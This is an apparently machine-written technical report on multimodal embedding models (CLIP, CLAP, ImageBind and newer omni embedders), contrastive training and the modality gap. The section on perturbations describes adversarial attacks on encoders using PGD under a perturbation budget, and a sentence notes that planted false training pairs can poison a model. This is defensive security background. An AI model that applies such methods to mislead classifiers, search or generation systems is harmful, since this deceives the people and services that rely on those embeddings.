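# Adversarial realignment of shared embedding models for images, audio and text

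## What a shared embedding space is and what it is used for

A shared embedding model is a neural network, or a set of networks, that turns images, sounds and texts into lists of numbers, all the same length. Things with the same meaning get similar numbers, whatever medium they come in. Search engines, classifiers, captioning systems and picture generators can then use these numbers instead of the original files. Adversarial realignment is an attack in which someone alters an input, the training data or the model itself so that an item's numbers match a meaning the model's designers did not intend. For example, a photograph of a dog might get numbers close to those for the word "piano".

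The list of numbers is an embedding, and the network that produces it is an encoder. A kind of input, such as image, audio or text, is a modality. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe an open Google model that outputs 768 numbers for every input, be it a sentence, a photograph or a recording. A list of 768 numbers is also a point, or vector, in a space of 768 dimensions, and it makes sense to ask how close two such points lie. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

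cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the encoders of some small model gave these results:

- a photograph of a dog: (6, 3, 2)
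- a recording of a bark: (3, 6, 2)
- the word "dog": (6, 2, 3)
- the word "piano": (−3, 2, 6)

Every one of these vectors has length 7, because the squares of its entries add up to 49. For the photograph and the word "dog" the products are 36, 6 and 6, so the similarity is 48/49, or 0.98. The other pairs work out the same way:

| | Bark | "dog" | "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
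| Bark | | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| "dog" | | | 0.08 |

The photograph, the bark and the word form a cluster, and "piano" lies outside it. Many models, including EmbeddingGemma 2, divide each embedding by its length before outputting it, so the cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding components.

These invented figures make the models look better aligned than they are. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) found that matching inputs from different modalities sit in only "relatively weak proximity". The paper measures how well a model aligns two modalities by averaging the cosine similarity over a set of matching pairs, such as pictures with their captions, and calls this average organic alignment.

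Alignment here means agreement of meaning between modalities, such as matching the sound of a bark to an image of a dog. In AI safety, the word usually means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, which is a separate problem.

### What systems do with the vector

Most systems that use embeddings have two stages. An encoder turns the input into a vector, and a downstream system (a classifier, search engine, captioner or generator) turns the vector into a result.

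Classification needs no training beyond that of the encoders. To sort photographs into categories, the system embeds a short text for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the photograph, and picks the category whose text has the highest cosine similarity to it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) popularized this method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP classified 76.2% of the test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This was about as accurate as the original ResNet-50, a network trained on those labels.

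Before CLIP turns similarities into probabilities, it multiplies them by a factor that it learned in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a category whose similarity to a picture is 0.05 higher than another's comes out e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. A picture therefore only has to lie slightly closer to "dog" than to the other categories on offer to be classified as a dog, even if it isn't close to "dog" in absolute terms.

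A search system embeds every item in a collection in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks the items by their similarity to it. A user can therefore search for photographs with a typed phrase, or for recordings with a photograph. Accuracy depends heavily on the modality. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, report that Google's commercial model put the right image first for 62.9% of the captions in MSCOCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. Audio search is less accurate. Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Audio*, tested ten retrieval models on finding a sound from a written description. The best of them put the right clip first for 41% of the descriptions in AudioCaps, which has 975 test clips, and for 23% in Clotho, which has 1,045. Both collections share clips with a large, widely used training set, which may inflate those scores.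 On a third collection without that overlap, but with noisier, machine-written captions, no model scored above about 8%.

The same embedding can be used to write a caption or generate an image. To write a caption, an instruction-following language model takes the embedding as part of its input. PandaGPT, one of the systems Zhang and colleagues attacked, works this way. To generate an image, a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, uses the embedding as a guide. In *IMAGEBIND*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) fed sound embeddings into the image decoder of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The decoder was designed for CLIP text embeddings, but it also produced images from the sounds because their embeddings lay where those of matching texts would have been.

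The DALL-E 2 case also shows why so many systems use the same encoder. A downstream system can process a vector the same way whichever modality it came from, so a developer can add audio to an image search engine without building a new one. Reusing an encoder also takes much less work than training one. Radford and colleagues needed 18 days on 592 graphics processors to train the largest of their ResNet models, whereas building a new classifier on top of a finished encoder requires only a list of category names. Most developers therefore use an existing encoder. If the vector is wrong, the error affects every system that relies on the encoder, so an attacker who can move the vector can affect those systems without knowing which ones they are.

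### The main models, and which ones accept audio

Four families of models appear repeatedly in the research on attacks. They all learn from matching pairs, by pulling the embeddings of each pair together and pushing the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart.

- CLIP (2021) joins an image encoder and a text encoder, which Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.
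- CLAP applies the same idea to audio and text, and Yoo and colleagues call it the dominant approach to searching audio with words.
- AudioCLIP adds an audio encoder to CLIP and trains on images, texts and sounds together.
- ImageBind (2023), from Meta, covers six modalities (images and video, text, audio, depth, heat images and readings from motion sensors) by pairing each of the others with images.

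ImageBind was trained without any pairs of sound and text, yet its sound and text embeddings align because both align with image embeddings. Alignment between modalities that were never paired in training is called emergent alignment.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues could name only two open models that handled images, audio and text in one space, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. In October 2026, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues compared eight newer ones, including two of their own, in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, and Google released EmbeddingGemma 2 the same month.

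| Open model | Parameters (billions) | Starting point | Video too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.74 | Gemma 4 | yes |
| Omni-Embed-Mini-0.9B | 0.94 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | yes |
| Omni-Embed-Mini-2.3B | 2.44 | Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | yes |
| BidirLM-Omni-2.5B | 2.45 | Qwen3-1.7B | no |
| omni-embed-nemotron-3B | 4.70 | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | yes |
| e5-omni-3B and LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B | 4.70 | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | yes |
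| e5-omni-7B and LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 8.93 | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | yes |

Five of the eight models that Kurpath and colleagues compare start from Qwen2.5-Omni, a chat model that takes in text, images, video and sound. So does the Omni-3B model in *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Their makers left most of Qwen2.5-Omni's parameters unchanged. Training LCO-Embedding-Omni-3B, for example, changed 120 million of its 4.7 billion parameters. Models that share so many weights may well share weaknesses, though a common starting model alone does not prove it.

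Newer models are also built differently. *Omni-Interactive Universal Embedder* (Wang, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from separate encoders connected only through their final vectors to embedders developed from large language models. In EmbeddingGemma 2, for instance, a vision encoder and an audio encoder each convert their input into a sequence of intermediate vectors. A single transformer, the type of network used in language models, then processes these together with any text and produces the embedding. One vector can therefore represent both a photograph and a question about it. For such a model, "encoder" in this report means the whole path from input to embedding.

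At least two commercial services accept all three modalities. Google's service page, *Gemini Embedding 2 model*, lists text, images, video, audio and PDF files as inputs, and customers can choose embeddings of 128 to 3,072 numbers. Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings accepts text, documents, images, video and audio, and has been generally available since 28 October 2025, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). Audio support is still far from standard. Shanbhogue and colleagues compared these two models with two other commercial models, Voyage-3.5-multimodal and an older Google model, neither of which accepts audio. The open model that Mistral, the French AI company, released on 30 November 2026 is for images, video and text, and audio is not among its listed inputs.

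### Perturbations, budgets and access

The best-studied way to move an item in the space is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model produce a wrong result. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, write the altered input as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the change. They distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong result, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. Realignment is mostly targeted. For example, an attacker may alter a photograph so that the model places it close to the word "piano".

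A perturbation has to stay small enough for people to overlook. The usual way to ensure this is a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel or audio value:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1 and state ε as a fraction, so a budget of 1/255 lets every value change by one step, which nobody would see.

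It may seem odd that a change nobody can see should matter to a network that recognises dogs. The reason is that an image contains a great many values, and small effects add up if they all push in the same direction. Take the simplest possible scorer, one that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. Let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Changing one value by 1/255 typically moves the score by about four millionths. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, and then every term contributes:

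150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the score behaves roughly like a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, that is an enormous shift. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, randomly moving each value up or down by 1/255 typically shifts the score by about 0.0015, some 390 times less. This is why a model can cope well with grainy photographs but still fail on a much fainter pattern computed to change the score.

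Real encoders are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others. The best direction therefore shifts as the image changes, and one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. In an attack on embeddings, it tries to raise the cosine similarity between the altered input and the attacker's target. At each step, PGD computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel or audio value to raise that similarity. It moves the values slightly in that direction, brings any that have left the budget back within it (the "projection") and repeats the process from the new input. Zhang and colleagues used PGD for their attacks on images and sounds. The method does not apply to text in the same way because a letter cannot change by 1/255, so attacks on text replace characters, words or phrases.

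An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient. An attack that uses the weights is called white-box, and anyone can mount one against the models in the table above, because their weights are public. White-box access to the encoder is enough; Zhang and colleagues assumed no access to the downstream systems. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Customers of Google's and Amazon's services, for example, can only submit inputs and read the resulting embeddings. Such an attacker must either use those embeddings to find a perturbation, or compute one on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the closed model.

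## How training aligns images, sounds and text

Shared embedding models learn from matching pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. During training, the model repeatedly takes one item from a pair and tries to find the other among wrong candidates. Matching items end up near each other because that makes the task easier.

Radford and colleagues first trained CLIP's image encoder together with a language model that predicted each caption word by word. This system learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained, ignoring their order. They settled on matching images with whole captions, which made training about four times as efficient again. People describe the same picture in many different ways, so predicting the exact wording is hard, and recognising the picture doesn't require it.

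### The contrastive loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Each training step uses a batch of N matching pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. Call the embedding of the i-th image uᵢ and the embedding of the j-th text vⱼ, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is

sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

A CLIP batch has N², or about 1.07 billion, such similarities, and only the N with i = j belong to true pairs. For each image, the softmax formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

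pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

Here k runs over all the texts in the batch, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to text j being the partner of image i. The symbol τ stands for the temperature, a small positive number. The lower it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. (The factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities is 1/τ, so a cap of 100 on that factor keeps τ at 0.01 or above.)

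The loss for image i is −log pᵢᵢ. It is zero when the true text gets probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A second set of probabilities covers the search in the other direction, from a text to its image:

qᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ/τ)

This time k runs over the images. The symmetric contrastive loss averages the two directions over the batch:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (log pᵢᵢ + log qᵢᵢ)

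Researchers usually call it InfoNCE. Every model described below trains with this loss or a close variant of it.

The gradient shows what the loss does to an embedding. Write the loss for image i as

ℓᵢ = −sᵢᵢ/τ + log Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

Differentiating it with respect to the similarities gives

∂ℓᵢ/∂sᵢᵢ = −(1 − pᵢᵢ)/τ

∂ℓᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ/τ for every wrong text j

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity of the true pair and lowers that of every wrong pair. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the pull towards the true text is exactly as strong as all the pushes away from wrong texts put together. For the image embedding itself, the direction of movement is

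(1/τ) (vᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ)

The sum is an average of all the texts in the batch, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The image moves away from that average and towards its true text, vᵢ. Once pᵢᵢ is close to 1, the average is almost the same as vᵢ, so the image barely moves.

The loss pushes the image away from some wrong texts much harder than from others. Suppose that τ is 0.01, the true text has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, one wrong text has 0.28 and the other 32,766 texts have 0.10. The wrong text at 0.28 gets a probability of about 0.12 and all the others together get 0.00006, so more than 99.9% of the push acts on one text. This is useful when that text describes a similar but different scene, but harmful when it is a good description of the image. Similarly, if a batch contains two recordings of rain, the loss pushes each one away from the other's caption. The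 loss also treats every pair in the data as a true match, so an attacker who plants false pairs there can teach the model false matches.

### Why a similarity of 0.30 can be enough

Take a model in which every true pair has a similarity of 0.30 and every other pair has 0.10. With a single wrong candidate and τ = 0.07, the value at which CLIP's training started, the true pair gets

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.20/0.07)) ≈ 0.95

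With a full CLIP batch and τ = 0.01, it gets

p = 1 / (1 + 32,767 × exp(−0.20/0.01)) ≈ 0.9999

| Temperature | Wrong candidates | Probability of the true pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| 0.07 | 32,767 | 0.0005 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 32,767 | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |

In the last row the loss is almost zero, although a similarity of 0.30 still means an angle of about 73 degrees between an image and its own caption. The pull bringing them closer, (1 − p)/τ, is about 115 times weaker than in the first row.

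The last two rows describe the same embeddings at different temperatures, yet the loss falls from 7.5 to nearly zero. CLIP learns its temperature along with its weights, so once the true pairs rank first, training can reduce the loss by lowering τ without changing the embeddings. The cap on 1/τ limits this, and Radford and colleagues needed it to keep training stable.

The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.5 to every similarity in the batch, or subtracting it, would leave every probability unchanged. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the true pair gets a probability of 99% if its similarity is 0.15 higher than that of each of the 32,767 wrong pairs. At τ = 0.07, the difference would have to be 1.05, so the embeddings in the true pair would have to be nearly parallel and those in the wrong pairs would have to point slightly away from each other. A model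 with a low temperature can therefore rank well even when images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.

The same holds for wrong matches. If an unrelated caption reached a similarity of 0.40 to the image in this example, it would receive more than 99.9% of the probability, even though their embeddings would still be 66 degrees apart.

Temperature and batch size both affected accuracy in experiments with ImageBind. Girdhar and colleagues trained small versions of the model and tested them on ESC-50, a collection of recordings in 50 categories of everyday sound. Accuracy was 56.7% at a fixed temperature of 0.05, 45.4% at 0.2 and 24.3% at 1.0. At a temperature of 1.0, a lead of 0.20 makes the true match only 1.2 times as probable as a rival. Larger batches, which provide more wrong candidates, helped up to a point. Accuracy rose from 39.4% with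 batches of 512 to 56.7% with batches of about 2,000, then fell to 53.9% with batches of about 4,000.

### Three ways to add sound

CLIP started from random weights and needed a very large dataset, which contained 400 million image-text pairs. To collect them, Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. Training went through the dataset 32 times, or about 390,000 steps. Collections of captioned sound are hundreds or thousands of times smaller, so audio models start from networks already trained to handle sound or language. These models differ mainly in what they match the sound with.

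CLAP models align audio with text alone. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) used 128,010 recordings with descriptions, roughly one for every 3,000 of CLIP's pairs. They started with an audio encoder already trained to classify two million clips and used BERT, a language model, as the text encoder. To measure how much of the alignment came from retraining these networks, they first froze both and trained only the final mapping into the shared space. This model classified 55.6% of ESC-50 correctly. Training the audio encoder as well raised this to 64.2%, training the text encoder instead raised it to 76.3%, and training both raised it to 82.6%, slightly above the human score of about 81%.

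The same model barely beat chance on speech. It recognised spoken keywords 10.6% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing, and a speaker's emotion 17.8% of the time, against 16.7%. Training can only align the features of a sound that its caption describes, and Elizalde and colleagues attribute the weak results to captions that describe events such as barking or rain but rarely what a person says or how they say it.

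A larger CLAP model followed the same year in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Wu and colleagues gathered 633,526 audio-text pairs with 4,325 hours of sound. They then added AudioSet, a set of 1.9 million YouTube clips with labels but no captions, and used a language model to turn the labels into sentences. Adding the 633,526 pairs to a small training set of about 55,000 raised the share of searches that put the right clip first from 12.0% to 15.6% on Clotho, but lowered it from 36.7% to 32.7% on AudioCaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder already handled sounds like those in AudioCaps, which come from AudioSet, and that training on the new pairs made it less suited to them.

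They also tried CLIP's own text encoder, which did far worse than RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, although it might seem the natural choice for a model that should one day cover all three modalities. On AudioCaps, it scored 6.0 out of 100, against 51.3 for RoBERTa, on a measure that gives more credit the higher the right clip ranks. The CLIP encoder overfitted the small training set, learning the training examples too closely and failing on new ones.

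A CLAP model's embeddings can't be compared with CLIP's because the two models have separate spaces. In *AudioCLIP*, Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021) built one space for all three modalities by adding two terms to CLIP's image–text loss, one for text and audio and one for images and audio. Each AudioSet clip supplied a sound, a video frame and the names of its categories as text. They first trained only the audio encoder, with CLIP frozen as its teacher, and then trained all three encoders together.

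The joint stage improved results on AudioSet but weakened CLIP's earlier ability to classify images. The score for finding AudioSet sounds from text rose from 23.5 to 30.8 out of 100, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 40.5% to 21.8%. Guzhov and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the difference between AudioSet's material and ImageNet's. Direct matching between images and sounds stayed poor, even though one of the three loss terms trained it. The score for finding sounds from an image rose only from 4.9 to 6.9.

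ImageBind avoids this damage by freezing its image and text encoders. Girdhar and colleagues took both from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on billions of image–text pairs, and then trained a new audio encoder to match two-second sounds from AudioSet with frames from the same videos. *Wav2CLIP* (2021) had already used video in much the same way to train an audio encoder against CLIP's frozen image embeddings, and ImageBind extended the idea to further modalities. Because ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, it performs exactly as OpenCLIP does on images and text, with 77.7% on ImageNet, and shares any weakness in OpenCLIP's image encoder.

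### Emergent alignment between sound and text

Girdhar and colleagues compare ImageBind's emergent alignment to translation systems that can translate between two languages without any examples of that pair, because both languages share a space with others.

A sound and a text that are both close to the same image are guaranteed to be close to each other only if both are very close to the image. If each had a similarity of 0.98 to the image, their similarity to each other would have to be at least 0.92. At 0.30 each, the guaranteed minimum is −0.82, which is too low to explain the effect.

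To estimate the similarity between a sound and its matching text, suppose that whatever the text embedding doesn't share with its image has nothing in common with the sound. The similarity is then the product of their similarities to the image, or 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. If the sound has a similarity of 0.10 to some wrong image, its similarity to that image's caption is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The right text still scores higher, but by only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the right image over the wrong one. An embedding model with margins this small would probably distinguish a dog from a thunderstorm but have trouble with finer differences.

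The measured results are consistent with this. ImageBind classified 66.9% of the sounds in ESC-50 correctly, compared with 2% for guessing, and nearly matched AudioCLIP, which had trained with category names. It did far worse at finding a recording from its caption, ranking the right clip first for 9.3% of captions in AudioCaps and 6.0% in Clotho. Both rates are still more than 60 times better than chance, and the right clip was among the top ten for 42.3% and 28.4% of captions, respectively. But CLAP models, which train on captions, ranked the right clip first two to four times as often.

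The table compares the models, including two from 2026 that start from language models. The last two columns give the percentage of captions for which the right clip ranked first.

| Model | What training matched sound with | ESC-50 accuracy (%) | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2CLIP | video frames | 41.4 | – | – |
| ImageBind | video frames | 66.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| AudioCLIP | video frames, category names | 68.6 | – | – |
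| CLAP from Elizalde and colleagues | captions | 82.6 | – | – |
| CLAP from Wu and colleagues, with AudioSet | captions | 91.0 | 36.1 | 16.1 |
| Omni-Embed-Audio, 7B | captions | – | 38.0 | 19.8 |
| AuroLA | captions | – | 42.1 | 25.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because some models were trained on the training portions of AudioCaps or Clotho and others weren't, and the test sets vary in size. When Yoo and colleagues ran a version of Wu's CLAP themselves, they measured 22.2% on AudioCaps. The gap between ImageBind and the caption-trained models is too large for these differences in training and testing to explain fully.

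Emergent alignment is nonetheless good enough to use. Girdhar and colleagues took Detic, a program that finds objects in a picture from their names, and replaced the embeddings of the names with embeddings of sounds. Without retraining, the program could then find a dog in a picture from the sound of its bark. They also added the embedding of a picture of fruit to that of birdsong, and a search with the sum returned pictures of birds among fruit.

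### Embedders built on language models

Omni-Embed-Audio, from Yoo and colleagues, is a simple example of an embedder built on a chat model, because it handles only sound and text. A single transformer processes both, as in EmbeddingGemma 2. The model averages the transformer's final outputs, and a small projection layer for each modality compresses the average to 512 numbers. Yoo and colleagues expected the shared transformer to narrow the modality gap.

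Yoo and colleagues kept the chat model's weights frozen and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains small extra matrices alongside the existing ones. Only 11 to 16 million parameters changed. The loss was the symmetric one above, with τ fixed at 0.07. They trained first on 275,618 recordings from WavCaps, a large collection of captioned sound, then on 91,256 examples from AudioCaps. They also trained some versions on 3,839 clips from Clotho. WavCaps contains 61% of the clips in the Clotho test and 18% of those in the AudioCaps test, so they removed the overlapping clips they had found from the training data.

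Qwen2.5-Omni-7B needed the contrastive step to match captions to audio. It ranked the correct AudioCaps clip first for 0.4% of captions before that step and for 38.0% after it. A chat model can process both a recording and a sentence without giving them similar embeddings, because its earlier training didn't require their averaged outputs to match.

Older designs remain competitive with those that start from a language model, at least for captioned sounds. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, a CLAP model called M2D-CLAP had the best result on AudioCaps, and a version of Omni-Embed-Audio had the best on Clotho. *Re-purposing Multimodal Large Language Models for Audio-Text Retrieval* (2026) describes AuroLA, which also starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and trains on pairs of sentences before training on pairs of sounds and texts. AuroLA did better on both benchmarks, reaching 42.1% on AudioCaps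 and 25.1% on Clotho without using the training portion of either. It was trained on a different sound collection, so the gain may come from the data as much as from the extra stage of training on sentences.

Models that also cover images and video train on broader mixtures of data. *e5-omni* (2026) combines pairs of texts with pairs that match text to images, video, sound and scanned documents, and learns a separate temperature for each modality. The learned temperatures were about 0.013 for text and images and 0.022 for audio and video. A similarity lead of 0.1 therefore makes one candidate about 2,200 times as probable as another for text and images, but only about 95 times for audio and video. *Ovis-Embedding* pools wrong candidates from all the processors used in training, so each item is compared with more of them.

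OmniUE, the embedder from Wang and colleagues, also lets a user point to part of the input, such as a region of a picture or a few seconds of a recording. It adds LoRA matrices to Qwen2.5-Omni and trains on about 3.5 million examples in batches of 1,024. It appends four learned tokens to the input, reads their values at every fourth layer and combines them into one vector, instead of averaging the last layer's outputs. Two further networks pick out objects and sounds and feed into the same transformer.

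Wang and colleagues tested it on MAEB, a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, eight of which involve searching from one modality to another. The scores for those eight are out of 100:

| Model | Cross-modal search |
|---|---|
| LCO-Embedding-Omni, 3B and 7B | 50.3 |
| OmniUE-7B | 47.7 |
| OmniUE-3B | 46.5 |
| Two CLAP models | 9.8 and 9.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, a chat model | 1.6 |

On MAEB, the language-model embedders score far higher than CLAP, although the two designs were about level on AudioCaps. Speech probably accounts for much of the difference. MAEB covers speech, music and everyday sounds in over 100 languages, whereas CLAP's captions contain little about spoken words. A chat model has already learned to connect spoken words with written ones, and contrastive training can build on this connection.

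Matching across modalities remains difficult even with larger language models. Yoo and colleagues found that going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters brought only marginal gains, and they suspect that the quality of the contrastive alignment is now the bottleneck. On their test set with no known overlap with the training data, the 7B model ranked the right recording in the top five for 22.9% of descriptions, compared with 47.4% when it searched written captions of the recordings instead.

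## Why matching items can still lie far apart

In almost every CLIP-style model, images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described this separation, called the modality gap, in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in models that match text with photographs, videos and medical images.

They measured the gap as the difference between the average image embedding, ū, and the average text embedding, v̄:

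g = ū − v̄

For CLIP, on 5,000 captioned photographs, the length of g was 0.82. This limits organic alignment. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, and its average over matching pairs can't be smaller than |g|². The average similarity of matching pairs is therefore at most

1 − 0.82²/2 ≈ 0.66

The gap is only part of the reason matching items lie far apart. If a photograph and its caption have a similarity of 0.30, as in the earlier example, their squared distance is 1.40. A gap of 0.82 contributes its square, 0.67, and the remaining 0.73 is scatter that differs from pair to pair.

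### Two narrow cones

The gap exists before training starts, because each encoder confines its embeddings to a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues found that the embeddings of different inputs had an average similarity of 0.99 in an image network with random weights, and between 0.47 and 0.56 in three trained encoders. Random noise inputs also produced a cone. The nonlinear steps between layers seem to cause the cone, since networks without them showed little of the effect. When Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times, they got 25 different cones, so two separate encoders start far apart even if they process the same data.

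Training does not merge the cones. Liang and colleagues shifted the trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the contrastive loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance and rose as the gap closed. This increase gradually disappeared at higher temperatures.

Two CLIP models trained from scratch at a temperature of 0.01 both ended with a gap between image and text embeddings. One started with the usual gap, which grew from 1.19 to 1.30. The other started with a gap of only 0.04, because its text embeddings had been rotated onto the image embeddings, and training widened it to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can also create one when there is almost none at the start.

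### Competing explanations

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to a combination of initialisation and the contrastive loss, while others attribute it to the loss alone. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training even with the other suggested causes removed, and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap".

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a similar test. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. There was only one modality and no initial gap, yet the two sets of embeddings ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01. At 0.09 the distance was only 0.07. Their explanation starts from errors that training can't eliminate. If a wrong text ranks first for an image, the loss at a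 low temperature is roughly

(similarity of the wrong text − similarity of the true text)/τ

Moving all the image's similarities closer to their average reduces this loss without correcting the ranking. The texts then form a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trace the gap to unequal information. A photograph contains far more detail than its caption, and the image encoder can't match the caption's content exactly without seeing the caption. Once the true pairs are as close as this allows, the loss can fall further only by pushing images and texts apart. To test this, they generated pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and shape, and changed how many of these attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with complete captions, training closed even a large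 initial gap. On real photographs, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

A further explanation is dimensional collapse, which means that embeddings vary in far fewer dimensions than the space has. In an untrained CLIP model with 512 dimensions, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, found that 25 dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation among image embeddings, and 230 dimensions for 99% of the variation among text embeddings. That leaves at least 257 dimensions in which each modality is nearly constant, but at a different value from the other. The loss produces no gradient along these dimensions, so the difference remains after training. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also consider collapse the true origin of the gap. They proved that the loss is lowest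 with no gap, even if each modality has to stay within a cone. But if images and texts lie in different hyperplanes, a gap remains at the minimum loss, equal to the smallest angle between the hyperplanes.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, dispute the last two explanations, collapse and unequal information. In one of their simulations, embeddings that varied equally in every direction still developed a gap. In another, embeddings that varied in only one direction ended with no gap, so collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. They challenge the unequal-information explanation with an example in which two images share one caption and the loss is lowest when all three embeddings are in the same place. The example proves that a shared caption need not cause a gap, but it has only three points and doesn't explain what Schrodi and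 colleagues measured when they shortened captions.

Researchers disagree partly because they address different questions. Yi and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss, whereas Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops, which can be away from that minimum. Initialisation alone is the weakest explanation, since a gap appeared in two experiments that started with almost none. Temperature has the most consistent support, because Liang, Mager, Chowers and their respective colleagues all saw the gap shrink or close at high temperatures.

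### How training can leave a constant gap

Chowers and colleagues treat embeddings as points that training can move freely, with no encoders behind them. In the notation of the previous section, pₖⱼ is the probability that text j is the partner of image k, judged among all texts, and qₖⱼ is the same probability judged among all images. Training moves text j in the direction

(uⱼ − vⱼ) − Σₖ ½(pₖⱼ + qₖⱼ)(uₖ − vⱼ)

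The first term pulls the text towards its own image with a weight of 1, and the sum pushes it away from the images. For a given text, the q values add up to 1, but the p values add up to a total Sⱼ that can differ from 1. The push therefore has a total weight of ½(1 + Sⱼ), so the text moves away from the images if Sⱼ is above 1 and towards them if Sⱼ is below 1.

Their first theorem assumes that each modality starts as a tight cluster and that the distance between the clusters is much greater than their width. They confirmed this pattern in 50 random initialisations of CLIP. Under that assumption,

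Sⱼ ≈ 1 + g · (vⱼ − v̄)/τ

A text slightly closer to the images than the average text has an Sⱼ above 1 and moves away from them, while a text slightly further away than average moves towards them. The same happens to the images, so the variance of both modalities along the gap shrinks.

The second theorem covers what happens once that variance has gone. Suppose that every image has the same component a in some direction and every text the same component b. The movement of text j in that direction is then proportional to

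½(1 − Sⱼ)(a − b)

If Sⱼ is 1, the pull and the push cancel and the text stops moving in that direction. The theorem assumes these totals equal 1 for every text and image for the rest of training. Training then aligns the modalities in every other direction but leaves this one unchanged. In the end, uᵢ − vᵢ is the same vector g for every pair, and g is perpendicular to every difference between two image embeddings or two text embeddings. The loss can be close to zero by then, because every true pair still ranks first.

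The assumption that the totals equal 1 is the hardest to satisfy. It holds when each image clearly matches its own caption better than any other, and each caption its own image. In the simulations, the totals were further from 1 at the start of training and approached it late. When they differ from 1, the gap can close, as it did in simulations at temperatures of 1 and above. The theorem therefore shows how a gap can survive training, but it does not prove that one always will.

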